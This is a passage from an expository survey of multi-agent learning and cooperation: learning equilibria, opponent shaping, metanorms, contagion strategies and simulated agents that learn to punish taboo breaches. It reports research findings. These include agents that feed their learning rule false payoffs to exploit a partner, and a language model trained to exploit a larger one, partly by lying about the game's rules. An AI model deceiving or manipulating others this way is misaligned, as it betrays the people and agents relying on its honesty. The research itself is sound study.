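In the proof, the deviant runs the same rule as everyone else but feeds it false payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it enters 0.9 when it receives 0.8, 0.02 when it receives 0.5, and 0.01 when it receives 0.2. The other agent cannot tell, so the pair behaves exactly as if the false payoffs were real. Counting the deviant's false payoffs, the pair's total is 0.52 if both cooperate, 0.9 if only the deviant defects, 0.8 if only the other agent defects, and 0.21 if both defect. The pair therefore settles on the highest total, where the deviant defects alone, and the deviant's true payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

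The theorem proves that such a game exists, but it doesn't show that such games are common. A developer would also need to know the payoffs well enough to choose the right falsehood.

### Agents that can see a breach

A learning rule can withstand deviation if the agents can observe more. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) treat the choice of learning rule as a move in a game between designers, who have no reason to choose the same one. In an efficient learning equilibrium, no designer gains more than a small margin by switching rules, whatever the game's payoffs are. Any advantage from switching must also disappear after a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the number of actions. If every agent follows the rule, each soon earns about what it would in a Nash equilibrium.

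Their two agents don't know the payoffs at first, but each sees the other's actions and payoffs. If each has two actions, they spend four rounds trying every combination in a fixed order. They then compute a Nash equilibrium and play it from then on. If one agent departs from this schedule, even during the first four rounds, the other starts pushing the deviant's payoff as low as it can. Unlike the hard-wired punishers in the warehouse, it may have to do this before it knows all the payoffs. It assumes that any untried combination would give the deviant nothing, and corrects the assumption as it learns more. The deviant soon averages no more than it could secure against a hostile opponent, and a Nash equilibrium never gives it less than that.

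In Shah and Marden's Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the Nash equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, so the agents would keep to the learning rule and earn 0.2 each. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore add a version that aims for the highest total payoff. Under this version, both agents would cooperate, and a deviant would get 0.8 once and no more than 0.2 a round afterward. After two rounds it would have at most 1.0, the same as if it had cooperated, and from then on it would fall behind. In some games, the highest total leaves one agent with less than it could secure alone, so this version also lets agents pay one another.

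The two papers are consistent because their agents have different information. A turbine agent that sees only its own output cannot distinguish a neighbour's change of learning rule from an ordinary feature of the wind farm, so it cannot single out a deviant for punishment. An agent that sees another agent's actions and payoffs can detect a breach of the schedule and work out which response would hurt the deviant.

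Brafman and Tennenholtz use a pair of games to show that seeing other agents' actions but not their payoffs is not always enough. The first agent has the same payoffs in both games and cannot see the second agent's payoffs. In one game, the second agent earns 9 if it follows the learning rule honestly and 10 if it acts as though it were in the other game, which cuts the first agent's payoff from 6 to 1. As in Shah and Marden's second proof, the deviant gains by behaving as though its payoffs were different.

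If all agents always receive identical payoffs, each needs to see only its own actions and payoffs. The agents can act at random until they have very probably tried every combination of actions, and then each repeats the action that gave its best result. The resulting combination is a convention, and no agent gains by leaving it.

Later work examines the assumptions behind the idea. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) notes that Brafman and Tennenholtz assume payoffs have a fixed upper limit. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (2012) applies the idea to auctions. It allows for agents that deviate without a motive and for a monitoring device that fails, as long as conditions eventually stabilize.

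### Misleading one's own agent

Deviation does not require changing the learning rule. Advertisers, for example, often enter a few parameters on a website and leave the bidding to its software. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether such users should give their agents truthful parameters. The agents in the paper minimize regret, meaning that over time each does about as well as if it had always played its best single action against the others' actual play.

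In one example, two firms sell the same product, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost, and the agents learn how much to produce:

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 each |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
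| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 each |

A firm that reports 3/8 makes its own agent produce too much. The rival's agent responds by cutting back, which more than makes up for the lower price. But the rival has the same incentive, and in the equilibrium between the two users, both report 2/5. Each then earns 28 percent less than if both had been honest. This is a social dilemma for the firms, while their customers benefit from the lower price. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both users end up better off misreporting than they would with honest reports.

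These agents see each other's actions after every round, but their learning rule never uses that information to punish or reward. Monitoring protects a learning rule only if the rule responds to what the agents see.

### Learners that steer other learners

Kolumbus and Nisan's users influence how their rivals' agents learn. A learning rule can do the same without its user's help, a method known as opponent shaping. It began with Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, a paper presented at a conference in 2018. An ordinary, or naive, learner adjusts its policy as if the other agent's were fixed. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies and V₁ is the first agent's expected payoff, a naive first agent changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). The new rule, called LOLA, instead tries to increase

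V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive second agent would take next to improve its own payoff. That step depends on how the first agent behaves, so the first agent has a reason to make cooperation pay for the second.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that pays −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. The average payoffs per round were:

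| First agent's learning rule | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent gains by switching to LOLA whichever rule the other uses. A naive partner gains too, with its score rising from −1.99 to −1.54, whereas Shah and Marden's strategic deviants leave the other agent with nothing. Pairs of LOLA learners usually arrived at tit-for-tat, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says this surprised the researchers. A more elaborate rule that anticipates a LOLA opponent scored only −1.17 against a LOLA learner, so two LOLA learners were in equilibrium among the three rules tested.

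Foerster and colleagues did not test LOLA against opponents that search more widely for a way to exploit it. LOLA also needs to know the other agent's payoffs and to know or estimate its policy. As *COLA* (2022) points out, LOLA assumes a naive opponent, which is wrong whenever both agents use LOLA.

Newer shapers need less information and can be much more one-sided. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to serve as a learning rule, rewarding it for the payoff an agent collects over a whole series of matches. The trained rule uses both players' actions but only its own agent's payoffs. After 50 matches of a Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's naive opponent cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds, while the shaper cooperated in 16.4 percent. When the researchers replayed the matches with the shaper fixed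 at its final policy throughout, the opponent cooperated in only 14.1 percent. The opponent's cooperation therefore came from how the shaper changed its behaviour over the matches.

The same shaper reached 99.8 percent mutual cooperation when paired with a copy of itself. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* offers an explanation of why exploiters might cooperate with each other. In that study, agents first learned to exploit a partner that adapts within an episode, and then two of these exploiters trained against each other. Each succeeded in making the other more cooperative. Shapers of different kinds may cooperate less. In Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, Lee and colleagues' shaper played against two other shaping methods that drove straight ahead. It did not swerve either, so they mostly crashed.

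*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the first tests on language models, using a small model with about 2 billion parameters. Two naive copies learned to defect against each other and earned 1 point each per round. When one copy was a shaper, which updated its weights only after watching its opponent learn over several episodes, it earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. In a Stag Hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled on the worse equilibrium, but every pair with a shaper reached the better one, and both agents earned 3.96. One agent that learns differently can therefore exploit its partner or solve a coordination problem, depending on the game. In these tests, the models could choose only between two fixed actions and could not talk.

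*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can talk to each other. In the main game, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine which agent gets 10 per coin and which gets 1. The agents exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way also learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, sometimes by telling it that scissors beat rock.

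The researchers then trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that favours actions good for the partner when the agent itself has recently done well, and actions bad for the partner when it has done badly. This produced reciprocators, which cooperate but retaliate against greed. The average payoffs per round were:

| Agent | Against a reciprocator | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
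| Reciprocator | 41.6 | 26.2 |
| Greedy | 30.0 | 27.5 |

This has the structure of a Stag Hunt. Among reciprocators, a greedy agent scores over 11 points a round less than it would by reciprocating, while among greedy agents, a reciprocator scores 1.3 points less than it would by being greedy. If agents meet at random, these averages imply that reciprocating scores higher once more than about 10 percent of agents reciprocate, although the 1.3-point difference is within the variation between training runs. Agents trained to cooperate unconditionally averaged only 37.1 against reciprocators, so complying without retaliating gave no advantage here, though it does in the fishery model.

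When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to beat a fixed reciprocator, the new agent learned to cooperate. Training the reciprocators was less reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a model from another family broke down. The training also requires access to the partner's rewards, so competing developers would have to agree to share them. Once trained, the agent needs only what it observes in the game.

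## Two models of punishment without an authority

Reciprocators deter greed because the same two agents meet repeatedly. In a large group, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so punishment has to come from other agents. Two papers model how a group could do this without police or a designer who builds punishers. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986), agents that see a breach can punish it, but doing so lowers their own score. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), agents cannot tell one another apart, and the victim of a defection starts defecting against the agents it meets next.

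### The norms game

Axelrod's population has 20 agents, and each gets one chance to defect per round. Defecting earns an agent 3 points and lowers the score of each of the other 19 by 1, while cooperating changes nobody's score. Each agent gets 0 if all cooperate and 3 − 19 = −16 if all defect.

Before choosing, an agent learns S, the probability that any particular other agent will see it defect. S is a new random number between 0 and 1 each time. Any agent that sees the defection can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2.

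Two inherited traits, boldness and vengefulness, determine what an agent does. It defects if its boldness is higher than S, and it punishes a defection it sees with a probability equal to its vengefulness. Each trait has one of eight values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and its starting value is random. After every four rounds, agents with payoffs at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Copying errors occasionally change a trait.

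If everyone else is fully vengeful, a defector can expect to lose 19 × S × 9 = 171·S, which is more than the 3 points it gains unless S is below 1/57, or about 1.8 percent. Vengefulness therefore strongly deters defection, but selection works against it. Suppose all the others always defect. A fully vengeful agent sees half of their 19 defections on average and loses 19 points a round by punishing them, while each defector loses only 4.5 points from that agent's punishment. Agents that leave the punishing to others are copied more often, and once vengefulness is low enough, so are bold agents.

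Punishing can still give the punisher an evolutionary advantage when there is only one defector, because the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. But Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, showed that the only stable state has full boldness and no vengefulness. Axelrod had run five simulations of 100 generations each, which ended in three different ways, and concluded that the norm would usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo ran 1,000 simulations for up to a million generations, and the norm collapsed in almost all of them.

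### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing agents that fail to punish. If an agent sees a defection and ignores it, each of the 18 agents not involved notices this with the same probability S. An agent that notices can give up 2 points to take 9 points from the one that failed to punish. An agent's vengefulness is its probability of punishing, both for defectors and for agents that fail to punish them.

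If everyone else is fully vengeful, a player who ignores a defection loses an expected 18 × S × 9 = 162·S points, while one who punishes it loses 2. Punishing therefore loses less if S is above 1/81, or 1.2 percent. The norm took hold in all five of Axelrod's simulations, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

Galan and Izquierdo found that the metanorm adds a second stable state, with full vengefulness and a boldness of 4/169, or 2.4 percent. This is higher than the 1.8 percent above because selection depends on how an agent does compared with the others. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. Punishment then takes an average of 171·S points from the defector and 2·S from each other agent, so the defector stays ahead if S is below 4/169. An agent that cared only about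 its own payoff would be less bold, so this state is stable under selection but is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Longer runs

When Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorms game 1,000 times, the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found. It usually collapsed as the simulations continued towards a million generations. Initial conditions made no difference in the long run, because copying errors can eventually turn any population into any other. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that without such errors, a population in which every agent had the same traits would never change.

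The norm is vulnerable because it keeps boldness very low. Agents then defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. Anyone who does see such a defection is also unlikely to be caught ignoring it, so forgiving agents gain an advantage. As vengefulness falls, ignoring defections that are easier to see becomes safe too.

Random drift has a similar effect. Often nobody defects, so every agent gets the same payoff whatever its vengefulness, and average vengefulness can change a lot before the next defection. The smallest boldness above zero is 1/7. An agent with that boldness defects only when S is below 1/7, so S averages 1/14 when it defects. The agent earns more than the others if 4 is greater than 169·V/14, where V is the others' average vengefulness. This holds when V is below about a third. As in the fishery model, compliance can be close to 100 percent while the willingness to enforce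 it disappears.

Galan and Izquierdo then changed Axelrod's assumptions one at a time. With a tenth as many copying errors, the norm collapsed much sooner and was less likely to recover, because the population could drift further between errors. They also tried three other selection rules that favour successful agents, and the results varied widely. One rule repeatedly picked two agents at random and copied the one with the higher payoff. Under this rule, the norm soon collapsed and almost always stayed collapsed. All three rules added more randomness than Axelrod's, which again let vengefulness drift further.

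Axelrod's metanorm also depends on extreme penalties. An agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting, but it can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo considered this unrealistic because people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but seldom at those who don't complain about it. When they divided both the penalty for not punishing and the points an agent loses by imposing that penalty by ten, the norm quickly collapsed. An agent that ignores a defection then loses an expected 16.2·S points, where S is the chance that the defection is seen. Punishing the defection is the smaller loss only if S is above 12 percent, and few defections are that visible in a population that mostly complies.

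Raising the gain from defecting from 3 to 10 strengthened the norm, perhaps surprisingly, and it held in almost all runs. The stable level of boldness rises to 11/169, or 6.5 percent, so agents that ignore defections are caught more often. By the calculation above, an agent with a boldness of 1/7 now has an advantage once average vengefulness drops below about nine-tenths. Defections therefore reappear while most agents are still willing to punish, and selection restores vengefulness before it drifts far.

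This result relies on each agent being equally vengeful towards defectors and towards those who don't punish them. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last if these two levels of vengefulness were independent, because agents could then follow the norm without taking on the burden of enforcing it.

### Learning in place of evolution

Evolution in the norms game works by copying successful agents. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, object that this requires agents to know one another's private strategies. Axelrod's agents also have to know about every violation and every punishment, which is unrealistic in an online network or an electronic market. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore replace evolution with individual learning, and let an agent punish another for failing to punish a defection only if it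 saw that defection itself.

These changes make the model usable where agents keep their strategies private, but the second weakens the metanorm. If seeing a defection and noticing that another agent ignored it are independent events, each with probability S, an agent that ignores a defection loses an expected 162·S² instead of 162·S. It then loses less by punishing only if S is above 1/9, or 11 percent, compared with 1.2 percent in Axelrod's version. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues also studied norm collapse over long runs and suggest that such collapse can motivate a group to set up a central authority.

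### A community of strangers

Kandori's agents have no separate way to punish. In each round, they are paired at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They don't know who their partner is and see nothing of what happens in other pairs. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with these payoffs:

| | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from complying | 1 | −0.5 |
| Payoff from defecting | 1.5 | 0 |

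Each agent complies until it or a partner defects, and then defects forever. Game theorists call this a contagion strategy. An agent that breaks the rule turns its partner into a defector, and in the next round both do the same to their new partners. The number of defectors doubles each round until they start meeting one another. An agent keeps complying only if it meets another complier, so if a share y of the population complies in one round, about y² will comply in the next.

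| Rounds since the first breach | Share of agents defecting | First breaker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.50 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 9 | 40% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 64% | 0.54 |
| 12 | 98% | 0.02 |

Over the first nine rounds, the breaker earns 3.8 points more than it would have by complying. After that, it earns less each round, and soon almost nothing. Let δ be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, and yₜ the share of compliers t rounds after the breach. Breaking the rule does not pay if

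1.5 × (y₀ + δy₁ + δ²y₂ + …) ≤ 1/(1 − δ),

where the right-hand side is the value of earning 1 in every round. With 1,000 agents, this requires a δ of at least about 0.89. If the same two agents always met, 1/3 would be enough.

Larger groups need more patience, but not much more, because defection spreads exponentially. In a group of a million, the collapse takes only about twice as long as in a group of 1,000. Wolitzky (2022) notes in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the threat deters a first breach as long as (1 − δ) × log N is small, where N is the number of agents. In *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*, Camera and Gioffré (2013) derive exact formulas for the payoffs after defection begins.

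### Why a victim must pass the defection on

The threat works only if victims carry it out. The victim of a first breach knows that almost everyone else still complies. If it defects, it gains 0.5 from its next partner but speeds up a collapse that will hurt it later. It can slow the collapse by giving up that gain and complying for another round.

What an agent loses by creating one more defector depends on how many there are already. The first defector sets off a collapse that would not otherwise have happened, while a second only brings it forward a little. For the group of 1,000, the losses are:

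| Value of the next round (δ) | Gain from defecting against a complier | Later loss if nobody else defects yet | Later loss if one other agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

If δ is 0.90, contagion works as intended, because an agent gains neither by starting a collapse nor by holding one back. If δ is 0.99, a first breach is even less attractive, but agents are so patient that a victim does better by complying for another round, which undermines the threat.

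The contagion strategy is then a Nash equilibrium but not a sequential equilibrium, which also requires agents to act in their own interest after someone has broken the rule. Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16* that Kandori solved the problem by assuming a large enough loss for an agent that complies with a defector. A victim that keeps complying risks meeting the original defector again, but in a group of 1,000 the chance is only 1 in 999 in the next round. With δ at 0.99, the loss from such a meeting would have to be about 70 instead of 0.5 to make the victim stop complying. The required loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of the group.

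### Mistakes and amnesties

Even when victims pass defection on, the contagion strategy cannot sustain cooperation if agents make mistakes. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents defects by accident once in 10,000 rounds. An accidental defection then occurs about every ten rounds, and within a dozen rounds of the first one, nearly every agent is defecting permanently.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved both problems by making the punishment temporary. At the end of each round, all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough, there is an amnesty and everyone returns to complying. A later loss then counts only if no amnesty comes first. With δ at 0.99 and a 1 in 11 chance of an amnesty after each round, agents weigh later losses as though δ were 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.90, so the second row of the table applies. An agent then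 loses more than the 0.5 it gains if it starts a collapse, but less than 0.5 if it passes one on.

This method works for any Prisoner's Dilemma if agents are patient enough. The amnesty can always be set so that an agent loses exactly as much by starting a collapse as it gains by defecting, and it always loses less by adding to an existing collapse.

Ellison showed that the agents can also do without the shared random number. They can split the rounds into ten separate games, with rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as the first game, and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as the second. A defection in one game has no effect on the other nine. Because the next round of the same game is ten rounds away, agents discount it by a factor of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

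With amnesties, mistakes do little harm if they are rare. If each agent defects by accident once in ten million rounds, someone does so about every 10,000 rounds, and an amnesty follows after 11 rounds on average. But if each agent defects by accident once in 10,000 rounds, new outbreaks start about as often as amnesties end them. Wolitzky notes that Ellison's result holds for a fixed population as mistakes become rare, but not if the population grows while each agent's error rate stays the same. The version without a shared random number has no amnesties, so cooperation in each of the ten games eventually breaks down for good.

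Contagion is also harder to sustain outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a victim that passes defection on at least earns more in that round. Pei contrasts this with a market where buyers decide whether to trust sellers. A buyer gains 1 by trusting an honest seller, loses 1 by trusting a dishonest one, and gets 0 by trusting nobody. After one bad purchase, a buyer still expects the next seller to be honest, so it has no reason to stop trusting, and the bad experience does not spread. Deb and González-Díaz worked around this in 2019 by delaying punishment until buyers can assume cheating is already widespread.

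### A few bad apples

An amnesty does not stop an agent that always defects, whether from a fault or because its developer built it that way. Ellison warned that with even one such player, "contagious strategies would not support cooperation", a passage Sugaya and Wolitzky later quoted.

Suppose that in the group of 1,000, k agents always defect and everyone knows it. If another agent joins them now, there will be 2k + 2 defectors in the next round. If it waits one round, there will be 2k + 1. Because the number of defectors doubles each round, joining now brings the collapse forward by log₂[(2k + 2)/(2k + 1)] rounds, and the agent loses about 1.5 points per round. Even if it values all future rounds equally, it loses only 0.62 points with one permanent defector and 0.39 with two. Defecting now gains it 0.5 points, so two permanent defectors are enough to make every other agent better off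 defecting at once, however patient it is.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved a much more general result, covering every strategy the agents could use. In a large anonymous group where some agents may always defect, the rest defect almost all the time in every Nash equilibrium. This holds however patient the agents are, and even if everyone sees who took every action, because anonymity prevents anyone from punishing a particular agent.

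The proof considers an agent that imitates a permanent defector. If there are ten permanent defectors, the imitator makes the group behave exactly as it would with eleven. When eleven is almost as likely as ten, the others have little basis for reacting differently, so imitation can lower the agent's payoff in later rounds only slightly. But imitation earns the agent more in every round in which it would have complied. In equilibrium, imitation cannot raise the agent's total payoff, so there can be very few such rounds.

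To put a number on this, rescale the payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Let c be the least by which a defector outearns a complier in the same round, and let Δ measure how much one extra defector changes the probabilities of the possible numbers of permanent defectors. The share of rounds in which an ordinary agent complies is then at most

Δ × (1 + c)/c.

With the payoffs above, c is 0.25, so the limit is 5Δ. If each agent independently has the same chance of being a permanent defector, Δ is the probability of the single most likely number of them among the other agents. For a chance of 1 percent, the limits are:

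| Number of agents | Expected permanent defectors | Highest possible rate of compliance among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6.3% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 0.63% |

When permanent defectors are rare, this limit depends on their expected number and hardly on their share of the population. A thousand of them would have nearly the same effect in a group of ten million as in one of 100,000.

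The theorem requires agents to be anonymous, meaning that an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. It also requires all pairs to be about equally likely to meet. With these payoffs, the proof allows the most likely pair to be at most about 1.22 times as likely to meet as the least likely pair.

Agents must also be uncertain about the number of permanent defectors, with each possible number about as likely as the next one up. If everyone knew that there were exactly ten, an eleventh defector would be detectable. Kandori's and Ellison's models are an extreme case of a known number, because everyone in them knows that there are no permanent defectors.

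Finally, an agent that defects must always earn more than one that complies in the same round. This is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not of a convention such as driving on one side of the road, where other drivers have no reason to join the few on the wrong side.

The same reasoning applies to cartels. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider firms that try to restrict output together, though some may always produce as much as they would without a cartel. As the number of firms grows, the industry's total profit falls to zero.

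### What recognition and records change

If agents can recognize one another, each can punish only the partners that have defected against it, by not complying when they meet again. A few permanent defectors then do little damage. But this punishment is a weak deterrent when the same partners rarely meet. In a group of 1,000 with δ at 0.99, an agent gains 0.5 points by defecting and loses only about 0.1 if that partner never cooperates with it again. The punishment would deter defection only if the group had at most about 200 agents or δ were at least 0.998.

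Wolitzky reports a further theorem that combining recognition with punishment by third parties also fails if (1 − δ) × N is large and some agents may always defect. Each agent learns only one partner's action per round, so keeping track of N agents takes on the order of N rounds, by which time any punishment is too distant to matter. Seeing the latest actions of a few randomly chosen agents does not help either.

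If partners can gossip before they act, telling each other what they know about everyone else, information about a defector spreads as fast as defection does in Kandori's model. The group can then punish that agent instead of everyone. As with contagion, this requires only that (1 − δ) × log N be small.

Recognizing individuals is still not enough if the group can only reward them. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies voluntary contributions to a public good in large groups where some agents never contribute. The group can provide the good if it is able to penalize individuals who don't contribute, but not if it can only pay those who do. An agent that contributes to neither the good nor the rewards still enjoys the good and does better than average, because the others pay for both.

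Kandori's second main result was that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label that a fixed rule updates after each round. Agents then need to read only their partner's label, so they don't have to remember each other or even have met before.

Real records may contain less. *Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies records that list an agent's past actions but not its partners'. On such a record, punishing a defector looks the same as breaking the rule, so an agent that punishes may damage its own standing. In *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017), each agent sees only a few of its partner's past actions, and a small fraction of agents are committed to fixed behaviour. The committed agents destabilize earlier schemes for cooperation, but the paper finds a new combination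 of strategies that sustains cooperation in various settings.

Records also fail if an agent can discard a bad one. On many online platforms, a seller can leave and return under a new name, so no punishment can leave it worse off than a newcomer. One remedy Wolitzky describes is to make newcomers accept worse terms until they have built up a record. This discourages cheating and rejoining, but it also hurts honest newcomers.

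People who write the record also need a reason to be honest. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other. Ratings from 2006 and 2007 show that sellers often waited for the buyer's rating and posted their own soon afterwards, especially when both were negative. A cheated buyer therefore had reason to fear retaliation for an honest report. In 2008, eBay changed its system so that only sellers received ratings.

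## Simulated foragers that learn to punish and to comply

A bad rating on eBay deters a seller only if other buyers take it as a sign of cheating. In Axelrod's and Kandori's models, all agents agree on what counts as a defection, but in a real market, one buyer may treat a delivery two days late as a breach of contract while another hardly notices.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, model a market with one seller, two buyers and no authority that can impose penalties. Each buyer pays a price P in advance, and the seller spends c to deliver what it promised. Sometimes the seller can save c by delivering something worthless to one buyer. The buyers can respond only by boycotting the seller for a round.

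A seller that cheats one buyer gains c now. Each buyer that boycotts it takes away a profit of P − c in the next round, which the seller values at δ times the same profit now. With n boycotters, cheating does not pay if

c ≤ δ·n·(P − c).

If P is 10, c is 6 and δ is 0.9, a boycott by one buyer reduces the seller's payoff by 3.6, and a boycott by two reduces it by 7.2. The victim therefore cannot deter the seller by itself. It needs the other buyer to join the boycott, even though the wrong did not harm that buyer.

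The buyers have different needs, and nobody can predict what another buyer will consider wrongful. If each followed its own standard, they would boycott in different rounds, and the seller would not know which deliveries to avoid. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution, such as a merchants' guild or the elders of a village, that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not but needs no power to enforce its judgments.

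The other buyer joins the boycott because, if it kept buying, the seller and the victim would infer that the classification no longer serves its interests and would stop expecting boycotts. Suppose a buyer pays 10 for goods worth 15 to it, and an undeterred seller would cheat it in one round out of ten. The buyer then earns 0.9 × 15 − 10 = 3.5 a round on average, which it gives up by boycotting. Ending all cheating would save it 1.5 a round, worth 13.5 over all future rounds. If the other buyer is sure to join in, boycotting pays as long as the public classification covers more than 3.5/13.5, or 26 percent, of what this buyer would call cheating.

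A shared classification can therefore work even if it doesn't closely match anyone's own standard. But it has to be stable, because a boycott today protects a buyer later only if the same acts still count as wrongs.

### Poisonous berries and a punishing beam

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers can calculate all this in advance. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives a shared classification to agents that know nothing at first and have to learn both to enforce it and to comply with it. Every agent learns from its own rewards, whereas most agents in Sun and colleagues' boycott complied by design.

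Each population has 12 agents with separate neural networks, and eight of them at a time forage in a small two-dimensional world for 1,000 steps. They see only the pixels around them and start by acting at random. Berries are plentiful, come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each, but the pink ones are poisonous. An agent that eats a pink berry gets only 1 point for each berry it eats, starting 100 steps later. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly tell which one was poisonous, a difficulty researchers call a credit assignment problem.

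Agents can also fire a beam at a neighbour. If a berry is taboo, an agent that eats it becomes marked, which means that it changes colour in the eyes of the others but not in its own. The payoffs from a hit are:

| Target | Punisher | Target's loss | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

An agent loses 20 points whenever it fires, but if it hits a marked target, it collects the 35 points the target loses. The hit removes the mark, so only one agent can collect. Firing is therefore profitable if more than 20/35, or 57 percent, of the targets are marked. An agent gains at most 4 points by eating a harmless taboo berry and loses 35 if another agent punishes it, so it does better to leave the berry alone if the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or 11 percent.

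Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, no berry is taboo. In the second, the "important rule", only the poisonous berry is taboo. In the third, the "silly rule", the poisonous berry and one harmless berry are both taboo.

Poison harms only the agent that eats it, so an agent that knew which berry was poisonous would avoid it whatever the others did. The important rule, which forbids eating that berry, therefore does not address a social dilemma. Punishment just helps agents learn what is good for them. But punishment is the only reason agents have to respect the taboo on the harmless berry.

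### Punishing comes before complying

In the populations without a taboo, agents soon stopped firing at each other, since hitting another agent never brought a reward. They never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, and the time they spent poisoned did not fall during training.

In the populations with taboos, agents first learned not to fire at unmarked neighbours. They then became better at hitting marked ones, and the number of these hits rose steeply. Agents began to eat fewer taboo berries only after that, and the number of hits fell because there were fewer offenders to punish.

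This order makes sense for agents that learn by trial and error. While the others still punish clumsily, an agent that eats a taboo berry often escapes punishment, or receives it too late to connect it with the berry. It can learn to comply only once the others punish quickly and reliably.

After the initial learning, groups with a taboo earned more in total than groups without one, even though every punishing hit lowered the group's total.

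### What a pointless rule adds

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the term "silly rules" for rules with no discernible direct effect on welfare, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. In its model, agents decide whether to stay in a group without being sure that it still enforces its important rules. Silly rules give them more chances to see whether it does. If these rules are easy enough to follow, the group copes better with sudden doubts about enforcement.

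Köster and colleagues also found that with two taboos instead of one, agents at first broke more taboos and punished each other more. Both numbers then fell faster than under the important rule alone. Late in training, agents punished each other less and ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many kinds were taboo. They also spent less time poisoned.

The researchers divided the training, which lasted about a billion steps, into ten equal periods and compared the populations' total rewards in each. Populations with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Total rewards did not differ significantly in the other periods, so the silly rule gave these populations a head start but no lasting gain in income.

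Köster and colleagues' explanation is that punishing is a more general skill than complying. An agent has to notice a marked neighbour, chase it and hit it, whichever taboo the neighbour broke. Complying means recognizing one particular berry and leaving it alone, and learning to do this doesn't help with any other berry. The silly rule creates more offenders to practise on, so agents learn to punish sooner. Better punishment then makes every taboo easier to learn, including the one on the poisonous berry.

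If that is right, populations that punish more in the first fifth of training should be poisoned less in the second fifth. They were, with a correlation of −0.79 across the 15 populations with the important rule. The correlation was −0.39 across the 15 with the silly rule, and that could be chance. The researchers point out that such correlations can mislead because the agents in a population react to one another.

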